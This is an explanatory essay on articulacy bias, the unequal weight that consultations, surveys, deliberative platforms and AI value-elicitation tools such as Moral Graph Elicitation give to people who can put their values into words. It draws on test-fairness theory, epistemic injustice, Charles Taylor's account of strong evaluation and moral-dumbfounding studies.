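# Articulacy bias in eliciting reasons and values from the public

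## How the public is asked for its reasons and values

Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value or why they hold a view. Governments use it before changing a law, survey researchers use it to understand public opinion, and AI developers have begun using it to decide how a chatbot should behave. Many of these procedures depend on participants saying or writing what matters to them. But people differ in articulacy, the ability to put reasons and values into words in the form a procedure requires. As a result, a procedure may give unequal weight to two people who care about the same thing, a distortion called articulacy bias.

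Suppose a town council plans to cut an evening bus and invites comments. Joan and Peter both object because some of their older neighbours cannot drive and would spend every evening alone. Joan writes a paragraph that explains this, mentions hospital visiting hours and proposes a smaller bus. Peter writes "it's just not right". The official who sorts the comments can file Joan's under the isolation of older residents and quote it to the council. The official can only count Peter's as another objection, because nobody could tell from it whether he minds about the neighbours, his season ticket or the way the council announced the cut.

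### Preferences, reasons and values

A preference is a ranking of options. Peter, for example, would rather keep the bus than lose it. A reason is something a person takes to count for or against an option, and Peter's is that his neighbours cannot drive. A value is what a person cares about for its own sake in such choices. Peter's is that old people should have company.

Preferences are the easiest of these to collect, since a tick or a vote is enough and a computer can quickly add up a million votes, but they leave a lot out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept, with no content beyond the idea that one option is better than another. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so anyone who knows only the preference will have trouble predicting how it extends to a new case. If the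 council drops the bus and offers taxi vouchers instead, it can't predict much from the votes against the cut about what voters will think of the vouchers, but it can predict Joan's view fairly well from her paragraph.

Disagreements also look different when people give their reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a dispute over the moderation of online speech. A record of preferences shows that one group ranks free speech above moderation and another ranks them the other way round, which makes the dispute look like a difference in taste. If one side says that open debate helps people find the truth, and the other that abuse destroys the dignity of its targets, they can debate those reasons and perhaps settle the dispute.

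Some political theorists treat giving reasons as a duty. Deliberative democracy is the view that citizens and their representatives should justify to one another the laws they impose. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson call the "reason-giving requirement" the first and most important characteristic of deliberative democracy. They argue that voting and bargaining are assertions of will that still need a justification, and that the people it is addressed to must be able to understand it. On this view, the winners of a vote owe the losers an explanation.

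### Questions, discussions and votes

The oldest way of getting reasons from large numbers of people is the open survey question. *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (Singer and Couper, 2017) defines an open question as one that does not limit respondents to a fixed set of answers, such as "What is the biggest problem facing the country today?" The paper traces the case for such questions to the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who in 1935 gave advice on the art of asking why. Lazarsfeld thought an open question could clarify what a respondent meant by an answer or show which aspect of an opinion was decisive. Open questions can also produce answers that the researcher had not foreseen. Before writing a questionnaire on abortion, for instance, a researcher might ask a random sample of people which actions they would count as abortion, and learn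 whether anyone includes contraception.

Open questions nonetheless lost ground to closed ones, mostly because they cost more. Somebody has to read each answer and assign it to a category, which survey researchers call coding. *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) attributes the dominance of closed questions to this expense, and denies that open questions had proved to be poor indicators of opinion. In 1966 the survey researcher Howard Schuman proposed a compromise called the random probe, in which everyone answers the closed question and a randomly chosen few also explain their answer in words.

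The respondent's only task in an open question is to put an answer into words, and they do it alone. In a written questionnaire, nobody asks what they meant, but language models are changing that. In *Dynamic Surveys* (2026), a model reads each open answer and writes a follow-up question. Peter could then explain what was not right about the cut, but he would have to compose a second answer to do so. *Dynamic Surveys* also warns that personalised follow-ups lengthen a survey and may overwhelm respondents.

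In a deliberative poll, people meet in person to discuss an issue. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988, and according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* organisers have run it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. They first poll a random sample of citizens, then send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together, typically for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups under trained moderators and work out questions to put to competing experts and politicians. They then answer the original poll again. In South Korea in 2011, the share who wanted humanitarian aid to the North to continue regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent during the event.

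Participants can answer the two polls without speaking. Between the polls, they talk in small groups and put questions to the experts. A participant who stays silent all weekend counts as much in the final percentages as the most talkative member of the group, but adds nothing to what the others hear before they make up their minds.

Polis, an open-source web platform in use since 2012, gathers people's views online with nearly no conversation. The organiser posts a topic and usually a few "seed" statements. Participants see one statement at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They may also add their own statements for others to vote on, though in some set-ups a moderator must approve them first. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, says statements are limited to 140 characters, and Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, advise that each should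 ideally express a single position. Taiwan's government used the platform when deciding how to regulate Uber.

The software turns the votes into a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and sorts people who vote alike into between two and five opinion groups. It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. To find common ground, it estimates for each group the probability that a member agrees with a given statement:

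P = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The rule estimates each group's agreement with a statement by adding 1 to the number of people who agree and 2 to the number of votes, then dividing the first sum by the second. These additions set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. The rule then multiplies the groups' estimates together, which keeps a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose two groups each cast 98 votes on each of two statements. If 97 people in one group and 29 in the other agree with the first statement, it scores 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29. If 59 people in each group agree with the second, it scores 0.60 × 0.60, or 0.36, and ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it in total.

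Participants in Polis can vote on statements without writing any, but someone has to write them. If Joan has posted that older people without cars will be stranded, Peter can express the same value by clicking "agree". If nobody has posted a similar statement, he must write one himself or the table of votes will not include that value.

The Habermas Machine takes the written opinions of a group's members and returns a statement the group might accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose work did most to revive the idea of deliberation. The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short paragraph giving their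 position and justification on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings using a rule for ranked-choice elections. The members then rank the top drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements in the same way, and the members rank those before choosing between the initial winner and the revised one. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

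Participants here write an opinion and a critique, and otherwise only read and rank. One model writes drafts from the opinions, and the other uses each opinion to predict how its writer would vote. Peter's four words would presumably give both models little to work with, though he could still rank the drafts he was shown and object to them.

### An interview with a language model: Moral Graph Elicitation

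None of these procedures includes a conversation with each participant about what they meant. Interviewers can do that, but interviewing thousands of people is slow and expensive, so a language model looks most useful here. In assisted articulation, a model questions the participant and then drafts a statement of their value. The best-documented example is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman developed with funding from OpenAI (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). It is meant to collect values that a company could use to train a chatbot.

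Its designers were dissatisfied with what people write without guidance. The AI company Anthropic had used Polis in 2023 to gather principles for its model, and the resulting statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Klingefjord and colleagues ask whether someone who votes for such a statement has any particular value in mind, let alone the same one as other voters. Edelman and colleagues raise a similar doubt about slogans, observing that a phrase like "Family Values" may signal political affiliation or be shorthand for a worked-out view about the welfare of children, and that readers can't tell which from the text alone.

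Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, the method defines values more narrowly, as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". Someone choosing where to have dinner with an old friend wants a restaurant that is open, and quiet enough for intimacy. Only intimacy is a value in this sense, because the person wants to honour it, whereas opening hours are a means to getting dinner. The designers make the definition more practical by asking what a person pays attention to when choosing. If two people both prize honesty, but one attends to the strength of the evidence behind a claim and the other to the ways a listener could misunderstand it, the method treats these as two values.

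In the trial, 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three contentious questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old leave the computer and do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6th rioters used. Participants first wrote what they thought ChatGPT should consider in its response.

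A chatbot running on GPT-4 then questioned them. It usually started by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value in question. If the participant answered with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule protects. It could also ask for an occasion on which the participant had lived by the value or, if none came to mind, for an admired person who embodies it and what that person would look out for. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, a plain-language report from the organisation behind the method, gives examples of what this questioning is meant to uncover. The advice that the girl should talk to her local religious leader may come from the thought that she needs wise mentors. "Her body, her choice" may rest on the recognition that people have to live with their decisions. The report concedes in a footnote that some rules have no underlying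 value, in which case the chatbot tends to find something else that matters to the person.

Once the chatbot has enough material and has checked that the things the participant attends to are more than means to an end, a separate prompt turns the interview into a values card, a short text with a title, a one-sentence summary and a list of things to attend to. For example, under the card "Igniting Curiosity", from the question about homework, ChatGPT should try to spark real curiosity, and the list includes moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Participants can ask for changes until they are satisfied.

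Many people will produce nearly the same card, so the system merges them using a process described in an appendix to the paper. Before the participant sees the new card, the software searches the existing collection for cards with similar lists, and a language model judges whether any of them expresses the same value. The test is strict as written, because a person instructed to follow one list would have to attend to exactly the same things as a person following the other. If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card instead and says how well it represents what he or she cares about. Some participants therefore approve a text that the model drafted from another person's interview. If there is no match, the new card joins the collection.

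The last step is to find out which values participants consider wiser than others. In the paper's sense, one value is wiser than another for a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, either because it clarifies what was important in the other or because it balances the other against further concerns. Because this is hard for a voter to judge in the abstract, GPT-4 writes short stories about invented people who move from one value to another. In one story, a parent who used to focus on instilling discipline comes to think that curiosity is a stronger source of achievement. Each participant reads three stories, chosen for their closeness to the participant's own card, and answers yes, no or not sure to whether the person in each story became wiser.

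If most voters agree, the system draws an arrow from one card to the other, and the cards and arrows together form the "moral graph". According to the Institute's report, the system discards an arrow when a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. The designers pick out the leading values with PageRank, the algorithm developed to rank web pages by the links that lead to them. If some voters find value A wiser than value B, and others find value D wiser than A, D gains from A's support, even from people who never saw D. The trial ended with 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes.

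Participants can vote without writing anything, after reading two cards and a story, but the interview requires a good deal of writing. Klingefjord and colleagues say that people are not used to talking about their values as things they attend to, and fall back on goals, rules and slogans, which is why the chatbot keeps asking. In the one interview they print in full, the participant wrote seven messages before a card appeared. But the messages can be clumsy and incomplete, because the model writes the card. If Peter answered that the woman next door sits in her kitchen every night, the model might draft something close to what Joan wrote unaided. He would then have to read the draft and decide whether it was what he meant.

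## What articulacy bias is and where it enters

Joan and Peter object to the bus cut for the same reason, but only Joan states it in her comment. Calling this a bias implies that people who hold the same value should have the same chance of having it count in the result. Let P(counts | v, s) be the chance that value v counts when the person holding it has skill s at putting values into words. A procedure has articulacy bias if this chance changes with s. A procedure can be free of this bias even if the chance is low. If the council drew one comment in ten by lottery and discarded the rest, it would lose most of what residents told it, but the lottery would give Peter's comment the same chance as Joan's.

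Skill here includes style, since an official may take a fluent comment less seriously if it contains slang. Skill also depends on the format of the procedure. Someone who can keep listeners interested for an hour may have nothing to write in a box headed "Grounds for objection".

### The same fault in examinations

Test designers have worked on this kind of problem for decades. They call what a test is supposed to measure the "construct", and score differences caused by anything else "construct-irrelevant variance". The standard example is a mathematics test with wordy problems, which partly measures reading. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* says that a mathematics test should not test reading, because that disadvantages particular groups, such as pupils still learning English.

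*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two forms of this fault. Irrelevant difficulty pushes some people's scores below what they know, and irrelevant easiness lifts others' above it, for instance when a candidate has already read the passage in a comprehension test. Messick uses "score" for any coding or summary of what people do, including questionnaires, so the distinction also applies to the official's pile of comments, where the construct being measured is what residents value. Peter faces irrelevant difficulty, while a retired planning officer who has written a hundred such letters benefits from irrelevant easiness.

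A second idea, differential item functioning, concerns how to detect the fault. *A DIF Primer* (Zieky, 2003) defines it as people from different groups, but with about equal knowledge and skill, performing in substantially different ways on a question. The definition fits a consultation if "equal knowledge and skill" is replaced with "the same value". A raw gap between groups proves little in either setting. Pensioners may mention loneliness more often than students do because more of them care about it. A gap suggests a fault in the procedure only if it appears among the people who do care about loneliness.

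Matching people in this way is hard. The Educational Testing Service, the American organisation for which Zieky wrote the primer, matches candidates by their total score on the test. The scores used to find unfair questions may themselves be unfair, so its staff first remove the questions that a preliminary analysis flags. A consultation has no total score. A researcher could ask people to choose among values written by somebody else, and then check who expressed their chosen value unaided. But their choices may depend on how well each option is written.

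The two ideas also don't always go together. If articulate people were spread evenly over every age group and social class, a comparison of groups would show no difference, but Peter would still lose out to Joan. A gap between matched groups can also be fair. Zieky gives the example of a question about breast cancer that women find easier than equally able men do. It belongs in a licensing examination for nurses, who ought to know the answer, but might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

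Whether skill with words biases a procedure therefore depends on what the procedure is for. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026) describes a fair test as one that gathers as much relevant information as possible "regardless of irrelevant individual characteristics", which leaves open which characteristics are irrelevant. Messick observes that skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably irrelevant to mathematical knowledge, yet American teachers' standards made it part of a broader construct called "mathematical power". Skill with words is likewise irrelevant if the council wants to know what residents value, but it may be relevant if the council wants the best case for keeping the bus.

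### Neighbouring problems

Several things besides articulacy bias can make one person count for more than another. A rough test for articulacy bias is to ask whether the result would change if the only difference were how much people had to put into words.

*Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation* (Pottle, 2024) describes many deliberative democrats as holding that a speaker's influence should match the strength of the reasons given. On this view, unequal influence is acceptable if it comes from better arguments, but not if it comes from money or arbitrary prejudice. Suppose Peter speaks at a public meeting against a cut to evening buses and changes nobody's mind. Joan then says that hospital visiting ends at eight and the last daytime bus leaves at six, and five supporters of the cut change their minds. If Peter said only that the cut wasn't right, Joan's greater influence isn't bias, because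 she gave the meeting a reason it lacked. But if he said "they can't get back from the hospital, can they, not after six", and nobody took any notice until Joan made the same point in full sentences, her greater influence came from her wording.

Pottle's article also shows why this distinction can be hard to draw. Researchers attribute the decline in American support for the death penalty to the argument that courts will execute innocent people by mistake. That argument does not challenge the belief in retribution, and Pottle suggests that the case for rehabilitation is harder to win because retribution is generally accepted. A familiar argument is easier to make and accept, so its success does not prove that it was the stronger one.

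A sample is unrepresentative when the people who take part differ from the public as a whole. Verba (1996), in *The Citizen as Respondent*, argues that sample surveys come closest to an unbiased representation of the public, because answering one requires no resources. That is nearly true of ticking a box, but giving reasons in a blank space requires the ability to put them into words. Suppose a council posts a form to a thousand randomly chosen households. One woman sees "Please explain your answer" and puts the form in the recycling. Her neighbour is on holiday and never sees it. Both are missing from the sample, but only the first woman's absence is articulacy bias, because she would have returned a form with boxes to tick. The usual correction, giving extra weight to replies from under-represented groups, helps her less than it seems to, because the extra weight goes to people like her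 who did write, and they are probably the more articulate ones.

People who lack information about an issue can give the same non-answers as people who struggle to put their views into words. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and offered a random half of them a "don't know" option. That half gave no opinion 15 per cent of the time. The others, who could skip any question, did so 0.05 per cent of the time. The option raised non-answers by more than 20 per cent among the people who knew least about politics and by about 10 per cent among those who knew most. Respondents didn't have to phrase their own answers, so this difference is unlikely to come from difficulty with words. A high rate of "don't know" in a group is therefore weak evidence of articulacy bias.

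The estate tax drew the most "don't knows", 38.5 per cent. A woman who believes that children should be able to keep their parents' house might say "don't know" because she has no idea whether the tax affects ordinary houses, even though she could explain her value well. If she answers once somebody tells her who pays the tax, she was missing a fact. If she already knew who pays it, and an open question gets no more out of her than "it wouldn't be right", she has trouble putting her reasons into words.

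Requiring everyone to answer does not cure articulacy bias. Some people have no view, and leaving them out of a tally does not wrong them. One respondent complained to Elkjær and Wlezien in writing that the survey had asked about the estate tax again without the "don't know" option, making the second answer "forced and therefore invalid". Forced answers also affect the totals. Among the least informed, measured support for an infrastructure bill was 5.6 percentage points lower when the option was missing, as one would expect if some of them were guessing.

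"Don't know" can also hide a firm opinion. Berinsky (1999), in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion*, studied a 1992 survey in which 35.3 per cent of respondents gave no opinion on whether the federal government should see to it that black and white children attend the same schools. He used a statistical model that jointly estimated whether people would answer and what they would say. Those who answered were more favourable to integration than otherwise similar people who did not, and Berinsky concludes that some opponents kept quiet because they feared how they would sound. These people had a view and presumably the words for it, so a secret ballot might have brought it out, but help with phrasing would not have.

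### Three points of entry

Articulacy can make a difference before a person has stated a value, after it, or during the statement itself.

Peter may leave the box blank, so nobody learns of his value. An expression gap is a difference between groups in how often this happens. *Income inequality and opinion expression gap in the American public* (2022) draws on 596 surveys of nearly 700,000 Americans over 55 years. It finds that poorer people more often say "don't know" to an open question about the country's most important problem. Income is only a rough stand-in for articulacy, and some of these people may have lacked information or interest.

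Sometimes the words people need do not yet exist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice*, hermeneutical injustice occurs when a gap in a society's shared means of interpretation unfairly disadvantages someone. The usual example is sexual harassment. Before that concept was in circulation, even articulate women had trouble explaining what was happening to them.

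If Peter does write something, the official may give it less weight than Joan's paragraph. This difference in weight is an uptake gap when it occurs between groups. It overlaps with what Fricker (2007) calls testimonial injustice, in which a speaker is unfairly given less credibility because of the hearer's prejudice. An official who assumes from Peter's accent that he has not thought about the matter does him this injustice. But an official with no prejudice may still discount "it's just not right" because it is hard to tell what it means.

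Researchers isolate the effect of wording with a matched-guise test, which keeps the content the same and changes the manner of speaking or writing. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) applied this test to American consumers' complaints about financial firms. Two language models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, education levels, social classes and places, with instructions to keep every fact. Three AI systems then decided what the complainant should get. Complaints in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off writers did slightly better, but on 1,000 new complaints no gap in the rate of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Changes to relevant facts moved the decisions at least 49 times as much as changes of style did.

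Individual decisions were less consistent, with two versions of the same complaint receiving different monetary decisions between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Most of that was closer to noise than to bias. In the one system where Priest broke down the variation between versions, consistent effects of the supposed writer accounted for an estimated 1.6 per cent of it. Arbitrary decisions are also a fault, but a change of wording that is as likely to help Peter as to hurt him is not articulacy bias.

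The result is reassuring about style but less informative about Peter. The rewriting models were instructed to leave nothing out, whereas a person who struggles with words often leaves out the thing that matters. A complaint about a bank also contains sums and dates that the system can use, while a statement of value may contain little besides its wording.

A statement can also lose weight when it is summarised. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) warns that models might favour comments from educated people who know how officials write, because models learn to summarise mostly from formal texts such as news articles and government reports. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) measured a bias close to the predicted one in five models' summaries of European Parliament debates. The summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less training data, even when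 the models worked from official translations. Speaking order mattered more than language, however, and with the simplest method the models neglected whoever spoke in the middle of a debate.

Giving people's views little weight can also silence them. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* (2020) describes "testimonial smothering", in which a speaker limits what she says because she expects little credibility. If Peter's last three comments to the council had no visible effect, he may not send a fourth.

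Finally, a value may change when someone puts it into words. Peter might stand up at the meeting and say that fares are high enough already, because people often say that at meetings. The council then has a clear statement of something he doesn't much care about. An official or a model can make a similar change when sorting comments. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) examined model-written summaries of people's life stories and found that the models identified self-awareness as a value significantly less often for Black men. Altering values can distort a count more than silence does. If 45 people in 100 hold a value and ten of them stay silent, the value makes up 35 of the 90 statements, or 38.9 per cent. If those ten instead appear to hold something else, it makes up 35 of 100, or 35 per cent.

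### How a minority becomes a majority

A little arithmetic shows how expression and uptake combine. Suppose everyone in the town holds one of two values. Value A is that old people should have company, and the other is that the council should not waste money. The recorded share of A is

Σ n·e·w·a / Σ n·e·w

where the sums run over groups of residents. For each group, n is its size, e the chance that a member states a value, w the weight that its statements get, and a the share of its members who hold A. The formula assumes that a statement, once made, expresses the value its author holds, so a model that changes meanings would need a further term.

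Suppose 60 per cent of 1,000 fluent residents and 30 per cent of 1,000 less fluent residents hold value A. The true share is 900 in 2,000, or 45 per cent. Now suppose 90 per cent of the fluent residents and 50 per cent of the less fluent ones state their value.

| | Fluent | Less fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hold A | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| State a value | 900 | 500 | 1,400 |
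| State A | 540 | 150 | 690 |

With equal weights, A's recorded share is 690 in 1,400, or 49.3 per cent. If fluent statements also weigh 1.3 times as much as the others, A's share rises to 852 in 1,670, or 51.0 per cent, and the minority value becomes the majority one. A's share reaches one half when the fluent group has twice the total weight of the other group. Expression alone gives it 1.8 times the weight, so an advantage in uptake of about 11 per cent is enough to bring A's share to one half.

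For two groups of equal size, the error has a simple form:

recorded share − true share = (f − ½) × (a₁ − a₂)

Here f is the fluent group's share of the total weight, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares of the fluent and the less fluent who hold A. With equal weights, f is 900/1,400, or 0.643, and the error is 0.143 × 30 points, about 4.3 points. The error is zero if either factor is zero. If a tedious form halves both groups' response rates, f and the recorded share stay the same. Similarly, under the fairness guidelines of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), whether irrelevant material in a test is unfair depends on whether it affects everyone to about the same extent.

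Berinsky uses the same principle to explain when silence distorts a poll. Silence does no harm if whatever leads people to answer is unrelated to what they would answer. *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* describes a real case in which the two are related, though the unequal resource is information rather than articulacy. Ill-informed people choose "no opinion" more often and answer more randomly, so a small group with many well-informed members can sway the totals. Because the well-informed also tend to be affluent, polls can overstate support for conservative economic policy.

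### Unequal treatment with a correct total

Now suppose that 45 per cent of each group holds A. The fluent make 405 statements of A and the less fluent make 225, which is 630 in 1,400, or 45 per cent. Adding the weight of 1.3 does not change this share. The fluent still make 64 per cent of the statements, but this does not distort the result because they hold A at the same rate as everyone else.

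This reassurance holds only if both values are equally easy to state. People can say "Don't waste our money" without having to find the words, but they have no stock phrase for the thought of the woman next door sitting alone in her kitchen. If less fluent residents state the first value 70 per cent of the time and the second only 30 per cent, while fluent residents state either one 90 per cent of the time, A's recorded share drops to 38.0 per cent, even though the two groups hold identical values.

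Even if the total is right, the council cannot know this until it finds out what the silent residents think. The council also needs details that a total leaves out. Fluent and less fluent residents may be equally keen that old people have company, but they may live on different estates and need the bus on different nights, and most of the detail will come from the fluent residents.

The council's treatment of Peter also matters, even if Joan's letter serves his aim of saving the bus as well as his own letter would. Plenty of people are glad to let a more eloquent neighbour speak for them, but Peter did not choose Joan as his spokesman. Many of the theorists Pottle discusses value an equal say partly as a form of respect between citizens, apart from the decisions it leads to. Fricker's account similarly treats an unfair loss of credibility as a wrong to the speaker in his capacity as someone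 who knows things.

Residents may also draw their own conclusions and stop replying. Suppose the response rate among less fluent residents falls from 50 to 30 per cent after a consultation whose total happened to be right. If the next question divides the groups as the bus did in the first example, the recorded share of A will be 52.5 per cent, even if both groups' replies are given equal weight.

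## Holding a value and being able to state it

In the bus calculations, every resident held one of two values, including the residents who never stated theirs. The complaint of articulacy bias depends on that assumption. Peter may care about his neighbours but be unable to put it into words. Or he may just dislike the council's plan, and mention his neighbours only if somebody else brought them up. In the first case the consultation missed a value he held, but in the second he did not yet hold it.

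### Taylor's two kinds of chooser

Moral Graph Elicitation takes its definition of a value from Charles Taylor, who set out his view in the essay "What is Human Agency?". He began with Harry Frankfurt's observation that people have desires about their desires, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. Taylor thought people could assess their desires in two ways, which Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates with a day at the beach. Someone who picks vanilla ice cream over strawberry just feels like vanilla, but someone who abandons the ice cream to save a drowning child thinks the desire to save the child is worthier than the desire to eat, and would not want to be a person who went on eating.

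Taylor calls the first of these weak evaluation and the second strong evaluation. A person capable only of weak evaluation would be a "simple weigher", who works out which desires are stronger or easier to satisfy together and never asks whether any of them is base or admirable. If Peter were a simple weigher, he would compare the price of his season ticket with his council tax and object if he was worse off. As a strong evaluator, he might be ashamed of wanting the cut even if he stood to gain from it.

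Taylor credits the strong evaluator with articulacy as well as depth. The simple weigher can say that vanilla tastes nicer and little more, whereas the strong evaluator can use contrasts such as noble and base to explain why one desire should prevail over another. Taylor also holds that strong evaluation is essential to being a full human agent. Taken strictly, these claims imply that if Peter has no words for what is higher about his objection, he is only weighing preferences and falls short of full agency. They also imply that a council that records his preference leaves nothing out.

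It is hard to know how strictly to read this, because Taylor rarely explains what he means by "articulation". Scripter (2013), in the thesis *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor leaves the notion "woefully under-articulated".

### Finding the words

Taylor also claims that people start with a confused sense of what matters to them, and that putting it into words partly shapes it. Suppose Joan felt uneasy about the bus before she wrote her paragraph, and then hit on the word "isolated". She may now notice that the day centre has started closing on Wednesdays, and mind about that too, because it isolates the same people. If she had used the word "abandoned" for the same unease, she might have thought less about company and more about what the council owes people who have paid rates all their lives.

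Taylor holds that people putting their values into words have to try to be faithful to a largely inarticulate sense of what is important. That sense has no fixed outline to copy, but he does not conclude that people can make their values whatever they like. They can fail to be faithful to it, for instance by deceiving themselves. Meijer notes that Taylor went further in a 2011 essay, arguing that strong evaluations "track some reality" and are open to criticism when they are wrong about it.

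His last book on the subject, *The Language Animal* (2016), defends what he calls a constitutive theory of language, on which people can respond to such values at all partly because they have a language. This is a claim about language in general, not about the ability to fill in the council's form. Peter lacks that ability, but he has used language all his life to praise people and tell them off.

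### Flanagan's objection and Taylor's replies

The American philosopher Owen Flanagan objected that people can live by deep commitments they cannot formulate. For example, a woman may have fed every child who came to her door for forty years and have no explanation except that they were hungry. It seems wrong to describe her as a simple weigher, but she would be one if strong evaluation required a vocabulary for ranking desires as higher or lower.

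Meijer reports two other objections from Flanagan's *Self Expressions* (1996). Flanagan doubted that anybody fits either of Taylor's descriptions, since even the most ethical people scratch itches and plan holidays like everyone else. He also argued that if ranking one's desires as better or worse is enough, someone convinced that her taste in clothes is superior is a strong evaluator too. Meijer replies that Taylor used the simple weigher to show what human life would be like without strong evaluation, not to describe a type of person. Taylor can therefore accept that many choices involve no strong evaluation. He also did not confine strong evaluation to morality, so some judgements of style may qualify.

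These replies don't account for the woman at her door. To do that, Taylor has to give up the idea that strong evaluation needs a ready vocabulary, and in later work he did. In a 1994 reply to critics, he said his mistake had been to use the word "evaluation", which suggests something people actively do, and he denied that they must have articulated their outlook before they can act on it. His later definitions don't mention putting values into words. In *The Language Animal*, he describes cases where what people value strikes them as "not depending on our desires or decisions". The children's hunger presumably struck the woman that way.

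In a 2002 interview Taylor also offered what amounts to a test, which is to ask whether a person would mind losing a preference or concern. Someone might not care about losing a preference for some kind of ice cream, but would they be content to lose their concern about people being tortured? The philosopher Paul Johnston would answer that wanting to keep a concern is only another preference, and that nothing forces anyone to regard it as more. An elicitor doesn't have to settle that dispute, which is about whether values are objective. Taylor's question is useful in practice because people can answer it with a yes or no. Peter could say whether it would bother him to stop caring about the people next door, even if he could not say why.

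### Firm judgements without reasons

Taylor's revised position allows that people can hold values they cannot put into words, but it gives officials no way to determine whether a particular person who cannot state a value holds one. Psychologists have come closer to that question by studying people who condemn an act and then cannot justify their judgment. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) named this phenomenon in *Moral dumbfounding*, a research report from Lund University. Haidt and his colleagues defined it as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons".

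The researchers interviewed 31 undergraduates at the University of Virginia, using five tasks described in the lecture slides *Moral Dumbfounding*. One was the Heinz dilemma, about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, which the researchers expected to encourage reasoning. Two were stories about offensive acts that the researchers had tried to make harmless. In one, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In the other, a woman who works in a medical school's pathology laboratory cooks and eats a piece of a body donated for research. In the last two tasks, which were not about morality, the experimenter asked students to drink juice after dipping a sterilised cockroach in it, and to sell their soul for two dollars by signing a paper that said it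 was not legally binding. The experimenter argued against each answer, and the student then rated their confusion, irritation and confidence.

At first 20 per cent of the students said that Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. By the end of the argument 32 per cent said so, while the other 68 per cent still disagreed. Students made declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" without giving reasons more often for the incest story than for the Heinz story. They also admitted more often that they could not explain their judgements, both for the incest story and for the stories about the corpse and the soul. Haidt concluded that the students had judged from a flash of revulsion and looked for reasons afterwards. If he is right, a consultation that asks people why they object may collect reasons they came up with only when asked.

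Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had not believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret scored 83. The claim that sex would not damage their relationship scored about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them scored 20.

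Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings. The students could pick reasons from a printed list and add their own. The interviewer told 19 of them to take it as given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but across the group the average number of reasons picked from the list fell from 2.04 to 0.28. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. When asked directly, though, all 21 expected bad consequences. The researchers pointed out the contradiction to 17 students, who all agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressed, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if harm were impossible.

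A lack of words is unlikely to explain this, since the researchers had printed the reasons on a sheet. The students still held these beliefs but withheld them because an interviewer had ruled them out. This matters for designers of chatbots that question people about their values, because a participant who drops a reason under questioning may look exactly like one who never had it.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students three times over a semester. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had caused no harm and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if nobody is harmed, so they had no grounds for objecting. Four of the 14 had objected anyway. When interviewed, one withdrew her verdict, one gave up her principle, and one said he had only meant to report what society thinks. The fourth kept objecting and could not reconcile this with his other answers. The researchers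 therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53.

The figure is low partly because students counted as having a reason if they picked a suitable belief from a form four weeks after giving their verdict, even if they could not have produced it themselves. When the first survey asked students why they had answered as they did, 20 replies were bare declarations, such as "Incest is fundamentally wrong". The students who wrote them were more likely than the rest to choose, in the second survey, the statement that breaking a moral norm is wrong even if no one is harmed. Royzman and colleagues therefore suggest reading the declarations as shorthand for principles.

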